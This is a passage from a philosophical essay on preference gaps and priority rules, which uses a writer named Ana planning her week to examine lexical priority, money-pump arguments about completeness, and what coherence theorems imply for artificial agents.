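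Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extends the argument to every kind of lexical priority. One of its targets is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor choosing between a charity that relieves poverty and an art school that might produce a masterpiece. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority over relieving poverty, all charitable money should go to art, because almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing one. If the priority applies only when a masterpiece is certain, it never matters, because no donation is certain to produce one.

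If the compromise is a threshold for the probability of success, the right choice depends on how the donor groups her gifts. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and two artists need $10,000 each. With her support, each has an independent 9% chance of producing a masterpiece. If she evaluates each gift separately, neither reaches the threshold, so she should give both sums to the poor. But if she evaluates them together, the chance that at least one artist succeeds is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so she should support both artists.

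A defender could apply the threshold to the whole series of choices. Huemer replies that even a court that convicts only when extremely confident will almost certainly punish some innocent people over millions of trials, so this version would rule out almost any justice system for a large society. If each juror instead counts only the risks from their own past verdicts, two people on the same jury might need different standards of proof.

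Another option is to ignore very small risks. If you may ignore anything less likely than one in 5 million, you can drive to the pharmacy. But Smith describes a pile of 10 million identical pills, of which one is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The chance of handing your friend the poisoned pill is small enough to ignore. But every other pill is just as unlikely to be the one you hand over, so if you list each pill as a separate outcome, you have to ignore them all and have nothing left to weigh.

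Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. A fatal crash on a careful drive would be abnormal because something must have gone wrong, whereas picking the poisoned pill would not be, because it is just one of the pills in the pile. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson have published three objections to this theory. Smith responds to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggests ways to modify the theory.

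Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority. If certainly helping her father has some finite weight *W* for Ana, a chance *p* of helping him has weight *p* × *W*. A one in a million chance then has a millionth of the weight, and she can get on with her book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that tiny probabilities can still dominate a decision when the stakes are astronomical. Ana faces no such stakes in her week, so giving up lexical priority is a clear improvement for her.

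### Fixed weights

If Ana counts every hour equally, she chooses X, which scores 27. But a week with 31 hours of writing and nothing for her father or her fitness scores 31, which beats all three. To follow the weights she adopted to balance her ends, she would have to give up two of them. Other weights lead to the same problem. If hours with her father count double, Y comes first, but 36 hours of writing would beat its 35 points. As long as every hour of writing adds the same amount, enough hours will outweigh anything else.

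The philosopher Chappell describes a gardener with three kinds of flower who uproots two to grow more of the third. The gardener may end up with more flowers, but has abandoned the aim of growing all three. Similarly, Ana's total was a reasonable measure of how well she was doing as long as she was still pursuing all her ends.

She could instead add up the square roots of the hours, so that each extra hour counts for less than the one before. X then scores 8.2 and the 31 hours of writing score only 5.6, but 68 hours of writing would score slightly more than X. If she multiplies the hours together, any week that leaves out one of her ends scores zero, so a week with 40 hours of writing and 40 with her father, but no exercise, scores the same as a week in which she pursues none of her ends.

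A utility function can also represent a preference for balance, so a decision theorist can fairly say that nobody has to use such formulas. But a utility function only restates preferences Ana already has. She turned to a formula because she wanted an answer to cases she hadn't considered, which is also why the formula could surprise her.

### Exceptions

Ana could keep a simple rule and add exceptions. Her father comes first unless the difference is less than an hour. If he is ill, even ten minutes might matter, unless he would be asleep. She could also build the conditions into her ends, by aiming to finish the book provided that her father is well. Kim's marathon runner had a similar conditional goal, to finish unless doing so would cause lasting damage. When she realises that she is about to lose a toenail for good, it is no longer clear whether the condition tells her to stop.

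In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why nobody finishes such a list. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, and by adopting it the town has decided that a quiet park is worth keeping them out. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart thinks lawmakers have two handicaps here, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". They can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and because they never thought about toy cars, they never made a decision they could write down about how much peace to give up for children's play. When the case comes up, they have to choose, which makes their aim more definite.

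The town could avoid this by defining a vehicle in advance as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart objects that the town would then be settling the question "in the dark", and might have to keep out things it would have been glad to let in. Rules for interpreting the ban wouldn't remove the problem, because they would also contain general words that need interpretation.

*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits the 1958 debate between Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Fuller denied that the words of a rule can ever determine a legal outcome by themselves, and asked about a Second World War truck that some residents want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the town meant its ban on vehicles to keep it out.

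Ana's week with 12.1 hours for her father is like Fuller's truck. 12.1 is clearly more than 12, so making her rule more precise wouldn't help. She never settled how much of her other ends she would give up for a little more time with him. Hart's point about aims therefore applies to her, though his point about words does not. A defender could say she had settled this implicitly and the new plan only reveals her view. That may be true of such a lopsided trade, which she would probably have rejected at any time. It's much less plausible for a trade of five hours of writing for two extra hours with her father.

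### Ranked commands

Even a complete list of priorities doesn't always determine what to do. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, discusses a problem that logicians call the order puzzle. You are going to a party and have received three requests, from the most important person to the least:

1. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink.
2. Your best friend asks you to drive if you go to the party.
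3. An acquaintance asks you to have a drink with them if you go.

You can't do all of this. It sounds easy to follow the ranking, but there are at least three ways to do so.

| How you follow the ranking | What you do | Whose request you ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Look only at the requests that already apply, and accept each one that fits with those above it | Drink and drive | Your mother's |
| Refuse a request only if it directly contradicts a higher one that applies | Drink and don't drive | Your friend's |
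| Go down the list and keep each request that you can obey together with those you have kept | Drive and don't drink | Your acquaintance's |

The first method fails because your mother's request doesn't apply until you drink, and by then you have already agreed to drive and drink. Small repairs fix some cases but not others. Suppose your job requires you to go out, your mother wants you to wear a scarf if you do, and your friends, who rank lowest, want you not to wear one. If you consider only the requests that apply at the start, you go out without a scarf. You can fix this by also considering requests that start to apply as you work down the list. But if the scarf is a doctor's order and ranks above your job, you will have passed it before you decide to go out. You could return to the top after each step, but Hansen finds an ordering where this fails too.

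John Horty defends the second method with a story about Corporal O'Reilly. A colonel orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on. A major, who ranks lower, orders him to keep the window closed in winter, and a captain, who ranks lowest, orders him to turn the heating on in winter. Horty thinks O'Reilly should turn on the heating and open the window. He disobeys the major but has an excuse, because closing the window would mean disobeying the colonel.

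Hansen replies that O'Reilly has the excuse only because he turned on the heating. If he leaves it off and the window closed, he obeys both senior officers and disobeys only the captain. Hansen therefore favours the third method, which lets you obey a conditional order by making sure its condition never arises. This seems right when O'Reilly can still choose whether to turn on the heating. But Horty's excuse might well satisfy a court martial, so an army that wanted Hansen's result would have to tell its soldiers more than who outranks whom. If Ana ranked several conditional ends, she too would have to specify more than their order.

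### An agent with a full hierarchy

Computer scientists have built this kind of ranking into formal models of agents. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, describe an agent that ranks its goals in a list with no ties. It works down the list from the top, choosing each goal that is compatible with what it knows and with the goals it has already chosen. It keeps the others on the list but doesn't pursue them. It can also add or drop goals.

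In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order. It knows that it can be both rich and happy, but that getting a PhD would prevent it from being either. So it pursues wealth and happiness and sets the PhD aside. Then it goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich. The PhD is now the highest-ranked goal it can still achieve, so it pursues the PhD and stops trying to be happy. Khan and Lespérance point out that it does this even though happiness is still possible and it never dropped that goal.

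They regard this as an idealised form of rationality, because the agent always pursues the best set of goals that its ranking allows. They require a strict order because an agent with two equally important goals would need further instructions when those goals conflict. The advantage is that the agent never gets stuck as Ana does. But a person who had just gone bankrupt would probably ask whether a PhD was still worth being unhappy for. She might have ranked it above happiness when she expected to be rich and thought she would never have to choose between them. The agent can drop the PhD from its list, but its hierarchy gives it no reason to.

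Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) take almost the opposite approach in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*. They expect autonomous systems to meet conflicts that no designer foresaw, and ask what a system would need to know to resolve them. In one of their simulations, a computer commands a ship that has urgent orders to return to base. When the ship is 20 nautical miles from port, the computer learns that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. The ship has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port.

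The computer can weight the rescue and the return, and Jones and colleagues plot how different weights perform over 1,000 simulated voyages. One setting seems to balance the two well. But with those weights, the ship sometimes finds the sailor and then turns for home without picking them up. People generally think that once you have seen someone in the water, you have a duty to rescue them. A policy of turning back only while the sailor is still missing does almost as well on both measures and never abandons anyone in sight. So the computer needs to distinguish a sailor who may be out there from one it has found, which the weights didn't do.

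Priority rules fail in another of their cases, where pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the computer can protect only one. It has the same duty to all four, so ranking its duties doesn't help. Benn (1988), in *Reasons in conflict*, similarly argues that people who put rights above everything else still have to deal with conflicts between rights. In the simulation, the computer does best by estimating how much ransom it would save by going to each ship. But if it has ignored a message that some ships now have water cannons, it wastes its help on ships that could have defended themselves.

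Jones and colleagues conclude that a system must be able to update its picture of the situation, judge how reliable new information is, and sometimes decide whether to follow a duty by weighing the benefits and harms. They argue from hypothetical cases and didn't test what people would choose. Their improved rescue policy is still a rule, and it could go wrong if, for example, stopping for a sailor in sight would leave the ship without fuel in a storm.

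### In defence of rules

A rule can have a surprising result without being mistaken. Suppose Ana's rule of putting her father first means that she must refuse a job abroad. She didn't foresee this when she adopted the rule, but she may decide that refusing is right, because he would be alone if she left. She has then learned something about what her commitment to him involves. The six extra minutes are different. She adopted the rule to make sure that he had enough care, and six minutes do almost nothing for that. So when the rule has a surprising result, she can often tell whether she has learned more about her commitment or found a mistake in the rule by asking whether her reason for adopting it still applies.

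She can revise the rule when it fails this test. If she reconsidered it every week and dropped it whenever she disliked the result, her judgement about the particular case would make the decision and the rule would have no effect. But she can follow the rule in ordinary weeks and reconsider only when something unusual comes up. This solution is imperfect because she has to notice that the case is unusual, and when she is tired on a Sunday night, almost any excuse for skipping a visit might seem unusual enough.

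Rules also let other people rely on her. If her father knows she comes on Tuesdays and Fridays, he can arrange his other help around her visits, and her editor can plan around them too. Hart thinks people also need some legal rules that they can safely apply to themselves without asking an official, and that every legal system has to balance this against the need to leave some questions open until a case arises.

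Finally, Ana can reach an outcome she didn't foresee even if she follows no rule. Suppose she decides afresh every Monday and always takes X, which is permissible each time. After a year she will have spent 156 hours with her father, when she could have spent 624, without ever considering whether she wanted a year like that. Tenenbaum and Raffman would say that her pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice was, and a simple rule might have prevented it.

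### Which commitments do harm

Both ways of living can lead Ana to places she didn't foresee, so the lack of foresight can't be what makes a commitment harmful. Hart's discussion of killing suggests a better test. Lawmakers can't imagine all the circumstances in which people kill each other, but they can safely ban killing in advance because very few of those circumstances would change anyone's mind about the ban. The exceptions, such as self-defence, are fairly easy to describe. A rule about which side of the road to drive on is safe for a different reason. Either side would do, but it matters a great deal that everyone knows which one it is.

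Ana could adopt rules of both kinds. If she resolves to stop writing whenever her father is in hospital, she can't foresee which chapter she will be interrupting, but knowing would hardly ever change her decision. She loses almost nothing by fixing her visits on Tuesdays instead of Wednesdays. Lexical priority for any extra time with him, however, puts no limit on what she might have to give up, and the amount would often change her mind. Fixed weights have the same fault, although the gains in time with him have to be larger before she gives up everything else.

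It also matters whether she can reconsider before she loses anything. If she checks each new plan before acting on it, she will notice what is wrong with the week that has 12.1 hours for her father, and she can change the rule. But if she has already cancelled her contract with her publisher to make herself follow the rule, she may notice the problem too late.

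## Whether agents with preference gaps can be exploited

Ana can avoid harmful commitments by leaving some conflicts between her ends unsettled until they arise. Defenders of completeness argue that doing so can also harm her. In a money pump, somebody offers an agent a series of swaps. Her preferences allow each swap, but together they leave her with something she likes less than what she started with. If the gap in her preferences between plans X and Y exposes Ana to a money pump, she has a reason to fill it.

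### An hour lost in two swaps

Suppose Ana starts with plan X+ and someone offers to swap it for plan Y. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. That person then offers to swap Y for plan X, which is X+ with an hour less writing. She has no preference between Y and X either, so she may accept again. She ends up with X, although she prefers X+ and could have kept it by refusing the first offer.

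This is a fair test only if she knows from the start that both offers are coming. Anyone can lose to an exploiter who knows more than they do, so a loss through ignorance doesn't necessarily mean her preferences are bad.

Ana's preferences allow both swaps but don't force her to make either. She could keep X+, or take Y and stop, and either way she wouldn't prefer what she started with. An exploiter who wants her hour of writing may only get her to swap X+ for Y. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this kind of pump non-forcing and accepts that it is an implausible way to exploit anyone.

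People whose preferences form a cycle are much more vulnerable to exploitation. In the book's opening example, a professor in 1955 can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays a lot more. But she prefers the associate post to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each step up in rank brings more prestige for only a little less money. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original contract and $60 less.

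If she saw all three offers coming, she could stop after the first swap. But the dean can change his offers. He first asks for $20 to go away and leave her with the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. Accepting any offer ends the negotiation, and if she refuses them all, she keeps the full professorship for free. She reasons backwards:

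1. At the last offer, she would take the assistant post, because she prefers it to the full professorship.
2. So refusing the associate post would get her the assistant post. She prefers the associate post, so she would take it.
3. So refusing to pay would get her the associate post. She would rather have the full professorship and $20 less, so she pays.

She has paid for a contract she already had, and her preferences settled every step. Ana's two swaps don't work like this.

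### Why a loss she could have avoided might still count against her

Gustafsson argues that Ana's gap is irrational anyway. His argument has five steps:

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. So if Ana swaps X+ for Y and then Y for X, her sequence of choices is irrational.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
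3. The second swap isn't irrational. X+ is no longer available by then, so she only has to compare X with Y, and she doesn't prefer Y.
4. So the first swap is irrational, at least if she goes on to make the second.
5. Whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what she will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if she would have stopped at Y.

Gustafsson supports the fourth step by asking which choice the agent would regret. She gave up X+, which she prefers to X, in the first swap, but only Y, which she doesn't prefer to X, in the second.

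Ana should therefore refuse the first swap as a precaution. It might lead to a worse version of X+, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to X+. This protects her from the two swaps, but Gustafsson has another pump that turns her caution against her. She starts with X+ again and knows that she will get these offers in order:

| Offer | Writing | Caring for her father | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
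| 1 | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 1 |

Accepting an offer ends the series, and if she refuses all four, she keeps X+. At offer 4, she can have Y minus an hour of writing. She has no preference between that and X+, so she might take either. At offer 3, she can have Y. If she refuses, she might end up with Y minus an hour of writing, and the only other possible outcome is X+, which she doesn't prefer to Y. So if she is cautious, she takes Y. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between 19 hours of writing and Y, and she might take either. At offer 1, she can have X, with 20 hours of writing. If she refuses, she might end up with 19 hours, and the only other possible outcome is Y, which she doesn't prefer to X. So if she is cautious, she accepts X, which gives her an hour less writing than X+ and nothing in return.

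Gustafsson adds that it doesn't matter how unlikely Ana is to meet anyone who makes such offers. Whether she is rational shouldn't depend on her luck, so if her preferences would force her into an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The caution is hard to accept, though, because Ana could refuse all four offers. No refusal goes against her preferences, and if she knows she will refuse offer 4, refusing offer 3 carries no risk. Gustafsson answers that his argument assumes nothing about how sure she is of her later choices. He thinks the doubt comes instead from the idea that someone who has settled on a way of breaking ties would be irrational to depart from it later. That idea contradicts the third step, that options Ana has already given up make no difference to what she should choose now. The whole argument depends on this principle, which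 he calls decision-tree separability.

Tenenbaum would reject the second step instead, because he thinks Ana's habit of always reading one more article is irrational even though no single choice is. Gustafsson objects that a rule against such a pattern couldn't guide anyone, because nobody chooses a whole pattern at once. If the rule forbids completing the pattern, then the choice that completes it is irrational, and the second step holds. This objection works well for two swaps, where the completing choice is easy to find, but it is less convincing for Ana's reading, because no particular article stops her from finishing her book.

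### Remembering what she turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that agents with preference gaps follow a simple policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Ana has given up X+, so she won't accept X, and she keeps Y. The policy also lets her refuse all four offers in the longer series without worrying about what she might do at the end. By offer 4 she will have turned down Y, which she likes better than Y minus an hour of writing, so she knows she will keep X+.

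The policy doesn't make her act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive and she can foresee her choices. Suppose she turned down option A and now must choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because she prefers A to B. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer A to C. Everything she could reach by turning down A would be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A.

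The policy is harder for the professor to use, because to keep her contract for free she would have to refuse the assistant post at the last offer, although she prefers it to the full professorship. Andreou accepts such choices. As Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, Andreou thinks disorderly preferences can be rational, and that rationality may require people to choose against their preferences to avoid defeating themselves. Gustafsson replies that if your preferences already take account of everything you care about, it is irrational to choose against them. Ana doesn't need to take a side, because keeping Y goes against none of her preferences.

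In an online exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson pointed out that the book had already discussed this kind of policy as the "Conservative Approach", on which you stick to a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He accepts that the policy would block the pump if rationality required it, but he doesn't see why rationality would. When somebody offers Ana X for Y, she can no longer get X+, and X isn't worse than anything she can still get. The lost hour is a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket to a film you aren't enjoying.

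The comparison with sunk costs is weaker than it looks. It's a mistake to sit through a bad film because you paid for the ticket, since you would be happier leaving. But Ana gives up nothing she prefers by keeping Y. Her present preferences don't settle the choice, so she can base it on the past, much as she could toss a coin.

But this shows only that she *may* follow the policy. Gustafsson could say that if she may also break it, she can still lose an hour without making any single irrational choice, which his second step rules out. So anyone who thinks Ana's preferences are rational has to reject that step, as Tenenbaum does, or hold that her earlier choices can make a later one irrational. The second option is defensible, because if Ana took Y intending to stick with it, swapping it for X without any new reason seems like a failure to carry out her plan.

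Gustafsson also objects that avoiding money pumps can't be the whole case for the policy, because Ana could avoid them just as well by having complete preferences. That is true, but since both prevent the same loss, avoiding that loss also gives her no reason to choose complete preferences over the policy.

### What the theorems say

So far the question has been whether Ana is rational. Writers on AI safety have usually asked instead whether a very capable agent would in fact have complete preferences. Many have claimed that "coherence theorems" settle this by showing that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

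Thornley claims that no such theorem exists. He goes through the results that people usually cite:

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and neither does Savage's.
- Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. They restrict beliefs, not preferences.
- The complete class theorem does say that avoiding dominated policies requires maximising expected utility. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

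Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility theory from the idea that an agent shouldn't be vulnerable to losses. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness and assumed that preferences without cycles must rank everything.

One answer is that Thornley is only objecting to the word "theorem". If money pumps give capable agents a reason to satisfy the axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that agents who do so can be represented as maximizing expected utility. This is a fair description of how the argument should go, but it makes the conclusion only as strong as the money pumps, which Thornley argues rely on assumptions that may be false. A capable agent might follow a policy of not choosing anything worse than what it turned down. This policy depends on past options, and Gustafsson doesn't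 see why ignoring the past would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. He may be right, but an argument about what rationality requires doesn't by itself predict how an agent will behave. Gustafsson acknowledges this about people when he says that many of them may be irrational.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the pumps for transitivity, continuity and the standard form of independence also assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Gustafsson's earlier paper *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argues that the pump for transitivity depends on whether someone who can't compare careers in law and music has incomplete preferences or only indeterminate ones. If gaps are rational, much of the case for maximising expected utility has to rest on something other than these pumps. An agent with gaps still has to answer the pump against cyclic preferences and a pump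 against the preferences in Allais's example, because neither assumes completeness.

### Petersen's rule

Thornley's policy can be too strict when plans go wrong. Suppose Ana gives up X+ for Y, and then her father's day centre changes its hours, which makes Y impossible. She can still have X, or the compromise plan W. Taken literally, the policy forbids X because she turned down X+. But she lost Y through bad luck, and it would be strange if she then couldn't choose X.

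Sami Petersen, who works on decision theory, has proposed a rule that avoids this by judging whole plans, including what to do if something goes wrong. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

1. The plan is strongly maximal among those still available. (For transitive preferences like Ana's, this just means that she doesn't prefer another available plan.)
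2. No other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In the original two swaps, X and Y both meet the first condition when Ana gets the second offer. But ending up with X wasn't acceptable at the start, because she could have had X+, so X fails the second condition. Ending up with Y was acceptable, so she keeps Y. When the day centre changes its hours, she may choose X. If there was a small chance of the hours changing, the plan to take Y and fall back on X if they did was acceptable at the start, since she didn't prefer X+ to that plan.

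Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule can't be forced into a sure loss by their preferences, and that they never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain even when their preferences would allow it. The proofs require that the agent's preferences stay the same and that no cycle of options, each at least as preferable as the next, contains a strict preference. They don't require transitivity.

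The results also depend on how the agent plans. Some agents pick the best plan they can see at each point, without asking whether they will stick to it. The proof covers these agents if they know what will happen, or if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what they plan to do afterwards. Agents who reason backwards from their later choices, as the professor did, don't need that restriction. But they do need the second condition, since strong maximality alone doesn't always protect them, as Petersen shows.

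*On Money Pumps* (2001) shows that an agent can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps and take every opportunity for gain. The paper has to add two further conditions to derive an ordering of the options. So an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking all its options, and a defender of completeness has to argue for any extra conditions used to derive a ranking.

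### Whether she ends up with a ranking anyway

Critics reply that the policy prevents exploitation by eliminating the preference gap. After Ana swaps X+ for Y, she will always refuse X, so an observer would say that she prefers Y to X. As she turns down more options, remembering them restricts her choices more, until she acts just like someone with a complete ranking.

Petersen calls this narrowing "trammelling" and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent has considered its possible choices in advance. In one example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach. But it could have gone either way, so the prediction doesn't show that it prefers one to the other.

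Ana's behaviour over several choices can also rule out a ranking. Let Y+ be plan Y with an extra hour for her father. Suppose she chooses between X and Y+ in the first week and between X+ and Y in the second. Petersen's rule allows three sequences:

- X, then X+
- Y+, then X+
- Y+, then Y

It forbids X and then Y, because Y+ and then X+ would give her an extra hour of writing and an extra hour with her father. No complete ranking of the plans allows all of the other three sequences. A complete ranking that lets her choose either X or Y+ in the first week must rank them equally. Since X+ is better than X and Y+ is better than Y, that ranking must also put X+ above Y, so she couldn't choose Y in the second week. But an observer who watches her only once can always find a complete ranking that fits the sequence she chose.

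The worry is more serious when offers come as a surprise. Suppose Ana thinks she is only choosing between X+ and Y, and picks Y. Somebody then offers her X. To avoid ending up with less than she could have had, she must refuse X every time, although she has no preference between X and Y. Petersen accepts that this is real trammelling but proves that it has limits. If the surprise only gives her new routes to options she already had, no trammelling occurs. If it adds new options, the limit depends on dividing the options into classes, so that she can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. She always remains free to choose between the best options of the different classes.

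Ana's plans don't divide into classes like this. She likes Z less than either X or Y, so she can compare it with both, but she can't compare X with Y. Z would therefore have to be in the same class as each of them, while X and Y would have to be in different classes. Petersen has another result that doesn't need classes, but it only guarantees a free choice between options when the agent doesn't prefer anything else to any of them. Ana would like most weeks better with another hour of writing, so this doesn't help her much. She may well lose some of her freedom after enough surprises, but the argument doesn't show that she would lose all of it.

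### Filling the gaps in advance

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue for completeness on different grounds, claiming that agents with preference gaps have a reason to fill them. Wentworth once thought that a committee whose members can veto trades showed how an agent could do without a utility function, but *Why Not Subagents* withdraws that claim. In its pizza example, John and David bargain away their vetoes and so turn some of their chance of getting mushroom into a chance of getting pepperoni, which they both prefer.

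The same reasoning applies to Ana. Suppose there is an equal chance that she has X and somebody offers her Y, or that she has Y and somebody offers her X+. She can decide in advance how to respond:

| Swaps X for Y | Swaps Y for X+ | What she ends up with | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | X or Y | None |
| Yes | Yes | Y or X+ | X+, Y, X |
| Yes | No | Y | Y, X+, X |
| No | Yes | X or X+ | X+, X, Y |

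If she refuses both swaps, she has an equal chance of X and Y. If she accepts both, she has an equal chance of X+ and Y, which is clearly better. So she shouldn't refuse every swap she doesn't positively prefer.

If the chances are unequal, she can randomise. Suppose the first situation has an 80% chance and the second has a 20% chance. If she accepts both swaps, her chance of Y rises from 20% to 80%, and she might not want that. But if she accepts the first swap a quarter of the time and always accepts the second, her chance of Y stays at 20%. Her chance of X falls from 80% to 60%, and she gets a 20% chance of X+. Wentworth and Lorell show that an agent can always make a gain of this kind if it prefers one option to another, has no preference between a third option and either of those two, and gets the right offers. They conclude that an agent who avoids dominated strategies must maximise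 utility.

Thornley objects in a comment that *Why Not Subagents* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a veto rule that ignores later options. Suppose Ana has X and knows that she can swap it for Y and then swap Y for X+. Under the veto rule, she refuses the first swap and misses the extra hour. But if she plans ahead, she can take Y and then either keep it or swap it for X+, without needing a preference between Y and X+.

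Wentworth and Lorell recognise the problem that their committee members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They point out that this can make sense, for example when a designer chooses the preferences of an agent that will then act without looking ahead. They also admit that the members may not agree on terms if they expect different offers.

Their argument still shows that an agent who plans can end up acting as if she had a complete ranking, as Ana will once she adopts any of the three sensible policies in the table. But each policy fits a different ranking, and her preferences don't favour any policy over the others, so she could adopt one this month and another next month. Gustafsson says that if people have to change their preferences to escape exploitation, the original preferences still seem irrational. Ana, however, only has to make a plan, which she can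 do without forming a view on whether Y is better than X.

### How much support the pump gives to completeness

To follow the policy of never choosing something worse than what she turned down, Ana has to remember what she gave up, or at least the plan she made when she gave it up. For the two swaps, a note to keep Y if she takes it would be enough. She also has to foresee offers well enough to avoid giving up X+ for a set of options that are all worse. If she doesn't know that an offer of X+ will follow Y, she may turn down Y and miss X+, but someone with a complete ranking can also miss a good offer she didn't foresee.

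Gustafsson says that even an agent with a perfect memory would need a reason to care about what it had turned down, so memory isn't his concern. But memory matters a good deal in practice. If Ana forgets X+, or hands her diary to an assistant who never knew about it, her present preferences won't stop anyone from taking the hour. A complete and transitive ranking would protect her from these swaps without her having to remember anything, because she couldn't be willing to swap both X+ for Y and Y for X. This seems to be the best practical argument for completeness, and it is strongest for agents who make many trades and keep poor records.

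The money-pump argument is much weaker for someone in Ana's position. She can avoid exploitation by keeping track of a few plans for her week, while filling the gap would require her to rank X against Y without any basis. Remembering earlier offers doesn't protect the professor with cyclic preferences unless she also chooses against her preferences. So money pumps are a strong reason not to have cyclic preferences, but only a weak reason for an agent who can remember and plan to have complete ones.

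## What this changes for artificial agents

A software agent can record every offer it has turned down, so it could avoid exploitation without filling its preference gaps at least as easily as Ana does. But engineers usually give such agents a single score to maximise, so the agents rank every option, even if the people they work for couldn't.

### Recognising a hard choice

Wang argues that agents built as optimisers can't recognise a hard choice, meaning one between incommensurable options. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, repeatedly compares possible paths. It gives each a cost, which is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, energy use and keeping to the centre of the lane, and takes the path with the lowest cost. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims they express the right way to share out risk on the road. But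 fixed weights give every path a cost, so the software always ranks one path above another or treats them as tied, and can't represent them as incommensurable.

Some systems avoid weights by producing a Pareto front, the set of options for which any gain on one objective would mean a loss on another. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used this method to study how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers over a wider area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but the livers spend longer in transit, which costs money and can damage them. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies using US records. One policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. They compared the policies on measures including total deaths, regional differences in access, and transport distance. They then identified the policies on the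 front and left policymakers to choose among them.

A Pareto front doesn't show which of the remaining choices are hard. Ana's plans X, Y and Z are all on the front because each is best for one of her ends. Yet on her book score and father score, she prefers both X and Y to Z and has a gap only between X and Y. The front would be the same if she were indifferent between all three. Wang gives a more extreme example, in which an agent's objectives include both preventing atrocities and eating cake. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are then both on the front, though nobody would find that choice hard.

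Wang argues against having an agent treat a choice as hard whenever it gives each option a similar probability, because similar probabilities can also come from a tie or from ignorance about the options.

This matters most when people agree that no exact weights are correct. Experts could agree on which values an agent should serve, and also that several ways of weighing them are acceptable. An agent with one exact set of weights would then find a clear answer where all the experts see a hard choice. Wang adds that we would distrust someone who found the choice facing Sartre's student easy, and might distrust an agent for the same reason. That worry is less convincing because, as Wang concedes, people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that can't recognise hard choices either.

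Wang suggests building an agent from several scoring functions. Each function weights the objectives slightly differently, representing one acceptable way to balance them. If the same option scores highest on every function, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, it classifies the choice as hard. The same kind of set represented Ana's gaps, so an agent with her two scores would classify as hard the same choices she finds hard.

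Each function in the set is an ordinary optimiser, so the limit Wang identifies applies to agents with a single score, not to everything built out of optimisers. However, functions with different weights will rarely all produce a tie unless the options are identical, so the agent will classify most close calls as gaps. Someone also has to decide how widely the weights may vary, and a wider range makes more choices hard. Wang hasn't tested this remedy and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score.

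### Resolving one

An agent that has identified a hard choice could ask a person, pick at random, or deliberate until it has a preference. Wang counts only deliberation as resolving the choice. Sartre's student, for example, might change his preference by thinking about his situation until he cares more about the resistance. According to Wang, no known technique lets an artificial agent revise its objectives in this way. Some systems can adjust their own reward functions, but they follow procedures that people designed to serve the designers' purposes.

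It isn't clear that artificial agents need the ability to resolve hard choices themselves. Asking people works well for allocating livers, because policymakers have time to settle a rule that will cover thousands of cases. It would be dangerous in a car that had to consult its driver at every hard choice. Picking at random is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, though it seems wrong for a choice like the student's. Wang thinks we may need agents to resolve hard choices if we want to hold them responsible for what they do, because a random pick partly cuts the connection between an agent's internal states and its choice. But most philosophers doubt that artificial agents can be responsible for anything.

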